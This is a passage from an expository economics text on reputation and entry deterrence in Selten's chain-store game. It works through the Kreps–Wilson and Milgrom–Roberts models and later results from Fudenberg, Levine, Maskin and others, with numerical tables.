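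The table gives the result in Selten's 20 towns for different initial doubts.

| Initial doubt δ | Entrants certain to stay out | Weak incumbent's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 91 |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 73 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 61 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 43 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the doubt is halved, the incumbent loses about one more town at the end, however many towns there are. For any doubt above zero, the lost towns therefore become a negligible share of the total as the line gets longer, and a weak incumbent's average payoff per town approaches the full monopoly profit of 5. With no doubt, the average stays at 2 however long the line is. Kreps and Wilson point out this jump because it means that Selten's result describes a limiting case that has little in common with the cases closest to it.

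A small doubt needs a much longer line of entrants to deter entry when entrants stand to gain far more than they could lose. If they gain 9 from a peaceful entry and lose 1 from a fight, *b* is 0.9 and each fight multiplies the reputation by only about 1.1. With δ = 0.1, the threshold 0.9ⁿ falls below the reputation only when *n* reaches 22. In a 20-town game, even the first entrant therefore comes in, and a weak incumbent can expect no more than the 40 it would have earned without the doubt.

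The relevant length of the game is the number of encounters, whatever the stakes in each. Kreps and Wilson consider playing the game more often for proportionately smaller stakes. Suppose that the chain's 20 towns are split into 200 districts, each with its own entrant and worth a tenth as much. With δ = 0.1, entry is still confined to the last three districts, which now account for 1.5 per cent of the market instead of 15 per cent. The result is the same whether the chain faces many entrants or one rival with many chances to enter, provided that the chain knows the rival's payoffs.

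An incumbent may also be able to increase the doubt. The economists Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit had studied what a firm can do in advance, such as building extra capacity, to make fighting the profitable response to entry. Kreps and Wilson point out that a firm facing many entrants can do less. It has to make fighting possible, and perhaps make entrants think it slightly more likely that fighting would be profitable. In the table, raising the doubt from one in a thousand to one in ten is worth 18 to a weak incumbent, even though its payoff from a fight does not change.

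### Why one acquiescence is so costly

Suppose that entrant 20 comes in by mistake, with δ = 0.1. If a weak incumbent fights her, it makes nothing in that town, 5 in each of the next 16, and an expected 6 across the last three combined, for an expected total of 86. If it acquiesces, it makes 2 in every town, for a total of 40.

The difference is so large because acquiescing once permanently reduces the reputation to zero. The players are then back in Selten's original game, and every remaining entrant comes in.

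Fighting entrant 20 leaves the incumbent's reputation at 0.1, because either kind of incumbent would have fought. The incumbent has this reputation from the start because the entrants are unsure which kind it is. It fights early entrants to keep that reputation, whereas a firm is usually pictured as building a name for toughness through a series of early price wars. In this model, a fight raises the reputation only near the end, when a weak incumbent might well acquiesce.

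Kreps and Wilson had to assume part of this. A weak incumbent is supposed to fight for certain in the early towns, so an acquiescence there has zero probability and Bayes' rule does not cover it. They assumed that entrants would treat it as proof of weakness. A milder inference would also work. In the example, an early acquiescence need only cut the reputation from 0.1 to below 0.0625. Entrant 4 would then come in as well as the last three, and the incumbent would lose 3 in her town, more than the 2 it saves by not fighting. If the reputation stayed above that level, a weak incumbent would rather acquiesce, and the threat would fail.

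Kreps and Wilson admit that their model's setup favors their result in this respect. A reputation that is easily lost is worth more to its owner, because the owner will do more to protect it. The model makes a weaker case for deterrence when an incumbent's past concessions are easy to excuse as special cases, because entrants know that it can give way occasionally without losing much.

### Why there are so few fights

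A weak incumbent in the 20-town example is ready to fight for most of the game but rarely has to. Nobody enters in the first 17 towns. After that, it fights entrant 3 one time in three and occasionally fights entrant 2, for an average of about 0.37 fights per game. A long peace is therefore no evidence that the incumbent's threat is empty, since it would occur with either a strong incumbent or a bluffing one.

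The few fights also come at the end, when the reputation is close to running out. The demonstration effect suggests the opposite, that a firm fights its first challengers and is then left alone. This version of the model cannot explain why entrants would keep challenging a real firm that fights one early entrant after another. All entrants in the model have the same publicly known payoffs, so none has a reason to enter early. Kreps and Wilson get long price wars from a second model, in which the firm faces a single rival whose payoffs are hidden too.

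### How patient the incumbent has to be

All of this assumes that the incumbent values later profits as much as present ones. If it discounts them by a factor ρ per town, a fight can gain it at most *a*ρ/(1 − ρ) today, the value of keeping out every later entrant. This is less than the cost of the fight whenever ρ is below the threshold already given, 1/(1 + *a*), or 0.4 in Selten's game. A weak incumbent then acquiesces at the first entry, no matter how many towns are left. Each entrant knows this, so she faces the same decision as in a single town and enters if *p* is less than *b*. An incumbent that loses heavily in each fight and gains little from each deterred entrant has a small *a*, so it must be more patient for fighting to be worthwhile.

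If ρ is greater than 1/*a*, which is about 0.67 in Selten's game, the equilibrium already described still holds, with the same thresholds *b*ⁿ, except that undecided entrants now stay out at the rate 1/(ρ*a*). The rate has to change because a gain that arrives one town later must be somewhat more likely if it is to cover the cost of a fight. Patience beyond 1/*a* therefore makes the reputation more valuable but does not extend it to more towns.

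Between the two levels, the incumbent has to deter at least two entrants, not just the next one, to make a fight worthwhile. The early entrants still stay out if the line is long enough, but play near the end becomes more complicated. The same happens without discounting if *a* is less than 1. The entrants' choices then depend on what happened in the previous few towns as well as on the current reputation.

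Patience may not be enough if entrants have other ways of learning about the incumbent. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) starts from an equivalent patience condition and adds imperfect public news about the incumbent's type in every period. Over time the news tends towards the truth, so it wears down the reputation of an incumbent that is only pretending. A fight then keeps entrants out for a limited run of towns, until the news undoes its effect, and the expected length of that run is finite however patient the incumbent is. If fighting costs more than the run is worth, an incumbent with a low enough initial reputation cannot deter even the first entrant, and adding more towns does not help. When the news is weak enough, a patient incumbent still gets the full deterrence of the original model. As the news becomes almost perfectly revealing, Selten's result returns.

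### Which beliefs are plausible

Milgrom and Roberts gave up on the infinitely repeated game because it has too many equilibria to predict anything. Kreps and Wilson's model makes much more definite predictions, but it needs an assumption about how entrants interpret the incumbent's behaviour.

They illustrate the problem with two towns, *b* = 0.5 and a two-thirds chance that the incumbent is strong. In one sequential equilibrium, entrant 2 comes in, both kinds of incumbent acquiesce, and entrant 1 stays out after an acquiescence but comes in after a fight. Since both kinds acquiesce, an acquiescence leaves the probability of strength at two-thirds, which is enough to keep entrant 1 out. A fight never happens in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what she believes after one, and she can put the probability of strength at only one-quarter. Given those beliefs, even a strong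 incumbent would rather acquiesce to entrant 2 than fight her and attract entrant 1.

Kreps and Wilson find this equilibrium unreasonable because in it a fight makes the incumbent look weaker. They call beliefs plausible if replacing some of the incumbent's past acquiescences with fights, all else equal, never lowers the probability that it is strong. Every sequential equilibrium with plausible beliefs leads to the play described above, unless δ exactly equals one of the thresholds. These equilibria can still differ in what would happen after moves that nobody makes. For example, the entrants might regain some of their doubt if an incumbent that had already acquiesced were to fight.

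The assumption is mild when a strong incumbent is one that likes fighting. It would be more questionable if entrants thought that an incumbent with secure profits could ignore a small challenge, and that only a frightened one would make a show of force. Their beliefs would then not be plausible in this sense, and fighting them would not deter anyone.

### Which doubt to assume

Kreps and Wilson raise a more serious worry at the end of their paper. Because a small doubt can reverse Selten's result, they suspect that an analyst could get almost any outcome by choosing the doubt cleverly, and they add that "nothing in the theory of games will help" with the choice. They concede that their own approach rests on arbitrary assumptions about what entrants know, although they had criticised Rosenthal's for resting on arbitrary assumptions about how entrants behave.

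Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the suspicion was largely right. They showed that in long but finite games between two players who both stay until the end, almost any division of payoffs can arise in a sequential equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the other could force on it. The analyst only has to assume a suitable kind of unusual player, and the probability of meeting one can be as small as desired.

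In a simpler version of Fudenberg and Maskin's result, the unusual player follows an agreed pattern of play as long as everybody else does, and reverts to the one-shot equilibrium after any departure. An ordinary player then has a reason to follow the pattern too, because departing brings a single gain but gives up a small chance that the others would have kept to the pattern for the rest of a very long game. Any outcome that gives each player more than the one-shot equilibrium can arise this way. To support the wider range of outcomes, the unusual player has to follow a more complex rule, which includes holding the other player to the minimum payoff for a while after a departure. Fudenberg and Maskin conclude that finite games with small doubts have, in a formal sense, the same range of equilibria as endless games. They still find the approach somewhat useful, because people can argue about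 which kinds of unusual player are likely.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that the exact form of the doubt matters less when the uninformed players each act only once, as Selten's entrants do. A patient incumbent then does nearly as well as if it could publicly commit to fighting, provided the entrants give some probability to an incumbent that always fights. This remains true if the entrants also consider other unusual types possible.

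But deterrence requires the right kind of doubt. Suppose the entrants are unsure how much the incumbent loses from a fight, but everyone knows that it loses something. Every possible incumbent then acquiesces in the last town, so entrant 1 comes in whatever she has seen, and Selten's induction runs back to the first town as before. Weinstein and Yildiz prove a similar result for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. If it is common knowledge that the payoffs are close enough to the original ones, no reputation can form, however long the game lasts. Entrants can think the suspected payoffs very unlikely, but those payoffs have to be very different from the true ones. In Selten's game, a suspicion that the incumbent would lose 1.9 from a fight instead of 2 deters no one, while a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that it would gain from fighting keeps out 11 of the 20 entrants.

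The outcome also depends on why a strong incumbent fights. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, kept the Kreps–Wilson game but replaced the incumbent that likes fighting with one that can irrevocably bind itself to a plan at the outset. The entrants see the plan, with a small chance of error. All of them come in and the incumbent never fights, even though it could have bound itself to fight every one of them.

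The reason is that a weak incumbent would acquiesce in the last town where the plan calls for a fight, because it has nobody left to deter. Since most incumbents are weak, the entrant comes in. An incumbent that chooses its plan rationally foresees this costly fight and leaves it out. The same reasoning then rules out the fight before it, and so on. Announcing a tougher plan would not help, because the entrants know which plan is in the incumbent's interest and would treat any other announcement as a mistake. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude plans that involve chance, and allowing such plans might restore some deterrence.

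In the Kreps–Wilson model, an incumbent's strength is given, not chosen. A strong incumbent prefers to fight, so it fights the last entrant as readily as the first. A weak incumbent can profit from the entrants' doubt about its strength only if they believe that strong incumbents exist.

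## The Milgrom–Roberts model: varied entrants and the price of a reputation

Milgrom and Roberts get deterrence without assuming that any incumbent likes to fight. In their model, every incumbent that cares about profit loses money on each fight, and everyone knows this. Entrants are unsure only whether the incumbent calculates its profit, because there is a small chance that it fights anyone who enters. In earlier drafts, Milgrom and Roberts made entrants unsure about the incumbent's payoffs, as Kreps and Wilson did. They switched because the new version gave the same kind of equilibrium with simpler proofs and a stronger uniqueness result.

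In the Milgrom–Roberts model, entrants also differ from one another, and some will enter whatever the incumbent does. This makes it possible to calculate how much a fight can cost before a reputation is no longer worth having.

### The incumbents and the entrants

The incumbent gets 1 if an entrant stays out, 0 if it acquiesces and −*c* if it fights, so *c* is the cost of a fight divided by the gain from deterring one entrant. It equals 1/*a* with Kreps and Wilson's payoffs and 2/3 in Selten's game. The value of *c* varies among incumbents but is always above zero. Each incumbent knows its own *c*, while the entrants know only how *c* is distributed.

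An entrant gets 1 from a peaceful entry, 0 from a fight and *w* from staying out. Her outside option, *w*, is what her money could earn elsewhere, and only she knows it. She enters if she thinks the chance of avoiding a fight is greater than *w*, so the highest risk of a fight she will accept, *b*, is 1 − *w*. Every *w* is below 1, so all entrants come in if they are sure there will be no fight. Those with a *w* below zero cannot be deterred.

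Entrants also assign a small probability, ε, to the incumbent being a commitment type that fights every entrant by rule. (Strictly, ε is the ratio of this type's probability to that of a profit-seeking incumbent, but the difference is negligible when ε is small.) They may assign another small probability to the incumbent being a type that never fights.

Entrants might suspect such a rule for several reasons. The firm may be playing a larger game in which fighting pays, or it may have bound itself in advance. Its managers may also have conflicting aims, so that their joint decisions don't maximise anything. The possibility that the firm has bound itself is a weaker reason than it looks, since Adolph and Wolfstetter's incumbents could bind themselves and chose never to fight.

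Kreps and Wilson had to assume that fighting never makes an incumbent look weaker. Milgrom and Roberts don't need this assumption because their incumbent may fight by rule rather than from a taste for fighting. An incumbent that fights by rule can't acquiesce, so a single acquiescence proves that the incumbent is of some other type and returns the players to Selten's game. The sequential equilibrium is therefore unique without any further restriction on beliefs.

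### Deterring entrants without driving anyone out

John McGee and other economists who doubted that predatory pricing made sense argued that a rival who knows the low prices are temporary will wait for them to end, and that even if the rival left, higher prices would attract another. Milgrom and Roberts accept this for any single market, so every profit-seeking incumbent in their model loses money in the market where it fights. It doesn't have to recover that loss there or drive the entrant out, because fighting can deter entrants in other markets.

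To deter entry, a fight only has to make entering less profitable than staying out. Selten's businesswoman earns 1 by investing elsewhere and 2 from a peaceful entry. If a price war left her with 0.9, she might well keep her shop open, but she would have done better not to open it. The next businesswoman can see this while the first is still trading.

But a mild price war deters only entrants who are nearly certain it will happen. In this example the entrant would gain 1 if the incumbent didn't fight and lose 0.1 if it did, so she stays out only if she thinks the chance of a fight is above 91 per cent. In Selten's game, a full price war would leave her with nothing, so she stays out if she thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. An incumbent that saves money by fighting gently therefore needs a stronger reputation.

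Wilson (1987) describes the losses from such a fight as an investment. The return comes from later entrants, so the fight can be worthwhile even if the present entrant is certain to stay. Wilson wrote the paper, *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, for a workshop on deterrence held by a committee on preventing nuclear war.

### A cut-off for every town

If fighting is worthwhile for one incumbent, it is also worthwhile for any incumbent with a lower *c*, which could fight on the same occasions and lose less. Milgrom and Roberts rank the profit-seeking incumbents from 0, for the one with the highest *c*, to 1, for the one with the lowest. Each town therefore has a cut-off rank, and an incumbent that has never acquiesced fights if its rank is above that cut-off. The cut-off is lowest in the early towns, when many entrants are left to deter, and rises to 1 in the last town, where no profit-seeking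 incumbent fights.

When the incumbent fights, entrants learn that it either fights by rule or ranks above the cut-off. Milgrom and Roberts define the incumbent's reputation as the highest cut-off it has passed by fighting. The next entrant can use this number to calculate the chance of a fight.

Suppose there are ten profit-seeking incumbents for every one that fights by rule, so ε = 0.1. Let *c* fall linearly from 1.2 at rank 0 to 0.2 at rank 1, let entrants' outside options be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ignore discounting.

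With two towns left, the cut-off is 0.83, so the top 17 per cent of profit-seeking incumbents fight, along with those that fight by rule. After a fight, the last entrant puts the chance of another at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.17), or 37 per cent, because only an incumbent that fights by rule would fight her. She stays out if her outside option is above 0.63, as it is for 37 per cent of entrants, so a fight is worth 0.37 to the incumbent on average. Fighting costs the incumbent at the cut-off 1.2 − 0.83 = 0.37, so it breaks even, and incumbents that lose less by fighting make a gain.

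No other cut-off would work. If more incumbents fought, a fight would be weaker evidence and would deter fewer entrants, so the incumbents with the costliest fights would stop fighting. If fewer fought, a fight would deter more entrants, so more incumbents would fight. Working back through the earlier towns in the same way gives the following results.

| Towns left, including this one | Cut-off | Profit-seeking incumbents that would fight | Chance of a fight if nobody has entered so far | Chance of a fight after one in the previous town |
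|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 0 | All | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 42% | 47% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 17% | 25% | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | None | 9% | 37% |

As in Kreps and Wilson's model, a fight changes entrants' beliefs about the incumbent only near the end, because almost every incumbent would fight in the early towns. In Kreps and Wilson's model, all the entrants stay out until their threshold passes the incumbent's reputation, but in Milgrom and Roberts's, deterrence fades gradually. With four towns left and no entry so far, the 27 per cent of entrants with the poorest outside options come in and the rest stay out.

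The incumbents no longer have to randomise either. Each one compares its own costs with the cut-off, and its choice looks random to entrants because they can't see those costs. Milgrom and Roberts say that they let costs vary mainly to remove the need to randomise, and that incumbents with identical costs would also fight to deter entry.

The cut-offs fall if fighting costs less, the incumbent is more patient, the entrants have better outside options or ε is larger. Each change has what Milgrom and Roberts call a "snowballing effect". For example, if entrants have better uses for their money, fewer of them will risk a fight. A fight then deters more of them, so more incumbents are willing to fight, which makes entry riskier still.

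The possibility that the incumbent never fights leaves the cut-offs unchanged but encourages somebody to test the incumbent early. Suppose there is also one incumbent that never fights for every ten profit-seeking ones. With six or more towns left and no entry so far, an entrant then faces a 92 per cent chance of a fight instead of 100, and 8 per cent of entrants are willing to risk it. After the first fight, entrants know that the incumbent is not the kind that never fights, and the chance returns to 100 per cent. This is closer to the usual picture of predatory pricing, in which a firm fights an early challenger and is then left alone.

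Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the choice of rule can look arbitrary. They suggest counting a suspicion as robust if the behaviour it leads to does not refute it. The suspicion that an incumbent always fights meets this test for most of a long game, because profit-seeking incumbents imitate the rule and entrants see nothing to contradict it. The first fight, however, refutes the suspicion that the incumbent never fights. Entrants might also suspect other rules, such as fighting everyone until five towns are left and then stopping. According to Milgrom and Roberts, adding these would not change the general character of the equilibrium, as long as an incumbent that always fights remains possible.

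### The most that a fight can cost

Let *s* be the share of entrants who can't be deterred. The incumbent has to fight them too to keep its reputation. Even if everyone could see that a particular entrant was undeterrable, the incumbent could not make an exception for her. An incumbent that fights by rule would fight her as well, so acquiescing would reveal that this one does not fight by rule.

Suppose that there are very many towns left and that one fight convinces every later entrant that the incumbent will always fight. In each later town, the incumbent gains 1 with probability 1 − *s* and loses *c* with probability *s*. If it discounts by ρ per town, those towns are worth ρ[(1 − *s*) − *sc*]/(1 − ρ) today. The present fight costs *c*, so it is worthwhile only if

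*c* ≤ ρ(1 − *s*) / [1 − ρ(1 − *s*)].

If there are no undeterrable entrants, the limit is ρ/(1 − ρ), which gives the same patience threshold as Kreps and Wilson's model. With undeterrable entrants, the incumbent has to recover the loss from each fight in the quiet towns before the next such entrant arrives, because it will then have to fight again. The expression on the right is the expected discounted number of these quiet towns.

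The table shows the highest *c* at which an incumbent with a very long line of entrants would fight.

| Undeterrable entrants | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | As ρ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 99 | No limit |
| 10% | 0.82 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1 |

Patience makes a large difference if the incumbent can deter every entrant. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 then multiplies the limit on the cost of a fight by 11. If half of the entrants are undeterrable, the same change raises the limit by only about a fifth. However patient the incumbent is, the limit can't exceed (1 − *s*)/*s* times the gain from one deterred entrant. If one entrant in ten is undeterrable, that maximum is nine times the gain, because there are nine deterrable entrants for each undeterrable one.

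Fights are fairly cheap for Selten's chain store, with a *c* of 2/3. At ρ = 0.9, it would fight for its reputation even if as many as 55 per cent of the businesswomen were undeterrable. At the same ρ, a chain whose fights cost five times what it gained from a deterred entrant would give up fighting if only 8 per cent were undeterrable.

The limit does not depend on ε. A larger doubt lowers the cut-offs near the end, but an incumbent whose fights cost more than the limit still acquiesces at the first entry, however many towns are left. An incumbent whose fights cost less will fight if enough towns remain. If even the lowest possible cost of fighting is above the limit, no profit-seeking incumbent tries to build a reputation.

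Public news that wears down the incumbent's reputation also lowers the limit, even if every entrant is deterrable. In an example from Dilmé and Kolb, the incumbent loses five times as much from a fight as it gains from a deterred entrant, and ρ is 0.95. A patient incumbent could bear a loss of up to 19 times the gain if there were no news, but with the news in the example, even five times is too much for full deterrence.

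### How many entrants will test the incumbent

Milgrom and Roberts also ask how many entrants could challenge an incumbent that fights every time. In their example, the worst outside option is worth 0.75, so nobody enters unless she thinks the chance of a fight is below 25 per cent.

As in the Kreps–Wilson model, Bayes' rule limits the number of fights, however many towns there are. Each fight here more than quadruples the probability that the incumbent fights by rule, which starts at ε/(1 + ε) and can't exceed 1. So there can be at most 4 fights if ε is one in a thousand, 9 if it is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion.

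Making the doubt a thousand times smaller thus adds only five fights. But the entrants in this example are easy to deter, since each has at least three times as much to lose as to gain. If the worst outside option were worth 0.5, the bound for a doubt of one in a thousand would be 9 fights, the same as in the Kreps–Wilson example with *b* = 0.5. If it were worth 0.1, the bound would be 65. There is no such bound if some entrants are undeterrable, because they enter however often the incumbent has fought.

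As ε shrinks to zero in a game with a fixed number of towns, the share of profit-seeking incumbents willing to fight falls to zero, as in Selten's equilibrium. Unlike in Selten's, however, a fight would still have some deterrent effect if one occurred. In the two-town version of the example with ε = 0.1, the cheapest fight costs 0.2, and a fight has a 37 per cent chance of deterring the last entrant. As ε shrinks, that chance falls towards 20 per cent but never below it. If it were any lower, even the incumbent with the cheapest fights would acquiesce, so the last entrant would take a fight as proof that the incumbent fights by rule and would always stay out.

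### When both sides know the incumbent would rather not fight

The suspicion that an incumbent always fights entry can deter even an entrant who doesn't share that suspicion. In Milgrom and Roberts's example with three possible situations, the incumbent is a predator in *a* and an ordinary firm in *b* and *c*. The first entrant stays out even in *c*, where all three players know that the incumbent is ordinary.

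The first entrant always knows which situation she is in, and the incumbent knows that she does. In *c*, it is therefore common knowledge between them that the incumbent is ordinary. It is also common knowledge between the two entrants, since both recognise *c*. It is not common knowledge between the incumbent and the second entrant, because the incumbent can't tell *c* from *b*, and in *b* the second entrant would think the incumbent might be a predator.

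This one gap is enough to make the threat credible. A fight in *c* would gain the incumbent nothing, because the second entrant would come in anyway. The first entrant knows this, but the incumbent does not and would fight, so the first entrant stays out. Wilson uses a similar example to show that a fight can be rational even if both sides know it will hurt them and the entrant knows it will not deter anyone else.

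The predator can be less likely than one in three. The second entrant, whose outside option is worth 0.8, stays out if she thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance of a predator. The incumbent loses 0.2 by fighting and gains 1 by deterring her, so it is willing to fight if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that she is unsure. Both conditions hold if the odds of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 to 3 to 11, which makes the probability of a predator one in fifteen.

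Wilson notes that a fact can become common knowledge if somebody announces it to all the players, so that each sees the others hear it. In situation *c*, a public statement that the incumbent is an ordinary firm would tell none of the three anything new about its payoffs. But the incumbent would learn that the second entrant was already sure of this, so fighting the first entrant would not deter the second. The incumbent would therefore acquiesce to entry, and the first entrant, expecting this, would come in.

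## When the reputation effect weakens, vanishes or does harm

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, found deterrence by solving their models town by town. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that this is often unnecessary. A patient incumbent that faces each opponent only once earns nearly as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would by publicly committing to the action of its choice. This requires only that opponents see some chance, however small, that the incumbent always takes that action.

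In the chain-store game, a reputation for fighting earns the incumbent close to 5 per town. But this result depends on who the opponents are, what they can see and whether the incumbent lasts long enough to benefit. Changing these conditions can make a reputation worthless, and in some games an incumbent would be better off if it didn't care about its reputation.

### Counting the entrants who doubt the threat

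The proof, which Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sets out in a few steps, starts by supposing that the incumbent fights every time. As in the Kreps–Wilson model, each fight then multiplies its reputation by at least 1/*b*. The reputation starts at δ and can't exceed 1, so the number of fights, *n*, has a limit:

*n* ≤ ln δ / ln *b*.

With *b* = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, this gives the same limit of nine fights as before. Fudenberg and Levine added that the incumbent could choose to always fight in any equilibrium, so its chosen strategy must give it at least as high a payoff, or it would switch. The payoff from always fighting is therefore a floor under its payoff in every equilibrium, and finding this floor doesn't require working out the equilibria.

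In the worst case, all nine doubters come first. The incumbent earns nothing from them and 5 in every later town, so its discounted average payoff is 5ρ⁹ per town. The table shows this lower bound for an infinite sequence of Selten's entrants.

| Discount factor ρ | Floor if δ is 1 in 1,000 (at most 9 fights) | Floor if δ is 1 in 1,000,000 (at most 19 fights) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.94 | 0.68 |
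| 0.99 | 4.57 | 4.13 |
| 0.999 | 4.96 | 4.91 |

At ρ = 0.9, the guarantee is useless because the incumbent can always get 2 per town by acquiescing. The incumbent may still earn much more than the guaranteed minimum, as it does in the Kreps–Wilson equilibrium. At ρ = 0.999, even a one-in-a-million doubt guarantees it almost the full monopoly profit.

This removes most of the equilibria that had made the endless game unhelpful to Milgrom and Roberts. If entrants see even a small chance that a patient incumbent follows a rule of always fighting, its average payoff can't be close to 2. This holds even if they suspect that it may follow many other rules instead. They don't have to become convinced that it always fights. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, points out that they only have to expect it to fight the next entrant, whatever its reason.

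Fudenberg and Levine add a caveat for games in which one side moves after seeing what the other has done. An entrant who stays out doesn't learn whether the incumbent would have fought her. In the chain-store game this does no harm, because the incumbent wants her to stay out. But a shop that needs customers has a serious problem, because people who stay away out of distrust never see anything that might change their minds.

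The incumbent must also survive its fights. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that the players' actions can end early, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank. The game may then end before the incumbent has faced all the opponents who might doubt it. If each price war had a one-in-five chance of bankrupting Selten's chain, for example, the chain would have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving nine of them to collect the large profits that would follow.

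### A rival with a reputation of her own

An entrant who plays once has no reason to seem tougher than she is. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the incumbent faces a single rival who can enter repeatedly, and neither knows the other's payoffs. The rival may be weak, like the entrants in Selten's game, or strong, meaning that she can't be deterred. A weak rival may keep entering in the hope that the incumbent will think she is strong and give way.

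A strong rival always enters and a strong incumbent always fights, so the first to back down must be weak. If the rival backs down, she is in the same position as the entrants in the one-sided model and stays out until near the end. If the incumbent backs down, the players are in Selten's original game and the rival enters every time. Until one gives in, a weak incumbent and a weak rival both lose money in what economists call a war of attrition.

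The solution is tedious to work out town by town, so Kreps and Wilson let the players act continuously over a fixed period. Let *p* be the probability that the incumbent is strong and *r* the probability that the rival is. The two are evenly matched when

*r* = *p*ᶜ, where *c* = *b* / [*a*(1 − *b*)].

The exponent *c* is the rival's ratio of gain from a peaceful entry to loss from a fight, *b*/(1 − *b*), divided by the matching ratio for the incumbent, *a*. In Selten's game these ratios are 1 and 1.5, so *c* is 2/3. If the incumbent is strong with probability 0.1, the rival matches it only if *r* is about 0.215. She needs the stronger reputation because she has less to gain relative to her possible loss.

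If *r*, the incumbent's initial estimate of the probability that its rival is strong, is only 0.1, a weak rival gives up at the outset 60 per cent of the time. When a rival does enter, the incumbent therefore raises its estimate to 0.215, and the two fight on even terms.

A weak incumbent profits from its reputation only if the rival gives up at the outset. Once a war has started, the incumbent's expected payoff is no higher than if it had acquiesced throughout. When *r* is 0.01, its reputation is worth 95 per cent of the full gain from deterrence, because that is the overall chance that the rival never starts a war. The figure falls to 54 per cent when *r* is 0.1 and to zero when *r* reaches 0.215. Above that level, the weak incumbent, rather than the rival, may give up at once.

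During an even war, neither side is likely to give in soon. With Selten's payoffs, the incumbent has about a 1 per cent chance of giving in during the first hundredth of the period, and the rival about a 0.7 per cent chance. These small chances are just enough to make fighting for another moment worthwhile. They rise later, when there is less left to win.

Such a war can leave both sides worse off even if one of them wins. Suppose the period is worth the same as Selten's 20 towns. A weak incumbent that wins with eight towns left collects 8 × 5 = 40, the same as if it had acquiesced from the start. A weak rival who wins with ten left collects 10 × 2 = 20, the same as if she had stayed out. A war that goes on past the twelfth town therefore leaves both worse off than if they had not fought, whoever gives in. About 22 per cent of even wars last that long when the incumbent starts with a *p*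 of 0.1.

Such a war requires both sides to benefit from building a reputation. Kreps and Wilson compare this model with one in which a series of entrants each play once and all have the same hidden payoffs. A weak first entrant nearly always stays out, because she would take the loss from bluffing and only later entrants would benefit. The incumbent still fights the first few entries with substantial probability, since weak entrants would otherwise enter too.

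A rival who looks ahead can also weaken the reputation effect, even when everyone knows her payoffs. Many fights may teach her that the incumbent will keep fighting while she keeps entering. But, as Wolitzky explains, she may still suspect that it would treat her worse if she gave in, and past fights can't disprove this. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem therefore fails in general against a long-lived opponent, even one much less patient than the incumbent. The chain-store game avoids this problem because the incumbent can't hurt a rival who stays out. Equal patience creates another obstacle, however, because greater patience makes the incumbent willing to fight more often to convince her but also means she needs more convincing before she gives up.

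### Several challengers at the same time

Selten's 20 entrants decide one after another. If they all decided at the same moment and only once, fighting one could not deter the others, because they would already have decided. In simultaneous contests, a reputation can matter only if the contests last long enough for the entrants to watch one another and reconsider.

*Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1987) studies an incumbent that competes with several entrants at once, all of whom can see every contest. Under some conditions, the incumbent's reputation dominates play, as it does against a long sequence of entrants. In other versions of the game, adding entrants has a very different effect, so a large audience doesn't guarantee deterrence.

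They also showed that an incumbent may prefer each entrant to see only her own contest, even when its reputation would dominate play if entrants could see every contest. Selten's payoffs illustrate how being watched can lower an incumbent's payoff. Suppose entrants think there is a 60 per cent chance that the incumbent is strong, and half of them will enter regardless. If entrants can't see what happens in other towns, that 60 per cent chance is enough to keep the other half out. A weak incumbent earns 5 in each town where the entrant stays out and 2 in each town where it acquiesces to entry, an average of 3.5.

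If every entrant sees what happens in every town, acquiescing even once would show that the incumbent is weak. In a long line of towns, the incumbent therefore fights the entrants it can't deter, earns nothing in their towns and averages 2.5 per town overall. It would get only 2 per town once entrants knew it was weak, so the reputation is worth defending. But it would earn more if it could acquiesce in private.

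Opponents who stay in the game can weaken the incumbent further. In *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, a sufficiently patient dominant player facing one long-lived opponent can use a small doubt to get nearly its best available payoff, but competition among several such opponents can severely restrict its ability to do so.

### When others can't be sure what the incumbent did

Entrants may not be able to tell whether the incumbent fought, since a new shop could close because of a price war or because it was badly run. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) illustrates the problem with a firm whose customers can't observe its effort, only a result such as whether they had a good meal.

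The firm gets 2 per period if customers buy its expensive product and it makes an effort, 3 if they buy the expensive product and it skimps, and 1 if they buy the cheap one and it skimps. Customers want the expensive product only if they expect an effort. Suppose a meal is good 90 per cent of the time when the firm makes an effort and 30 per cent of the time when it skimps. If customers know the firm's payoffs, it can't average more than about 1.83 per period, however patient it is. The average stays below 2 because even a hard-working firm serves some bad meals, and customers have to respond to these by buying less for a while, or the firm would have no reason to make an effort.

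A small suspicion that the firm always makes an effort raises this limit. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to noisy observation in 1992, which guarantees a patient firm an expected payoff of nearly 2 in this example. But in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved that if the firm is ordinary, customers will almost surely find out eventually, and the reputation behind this gain will disappear.

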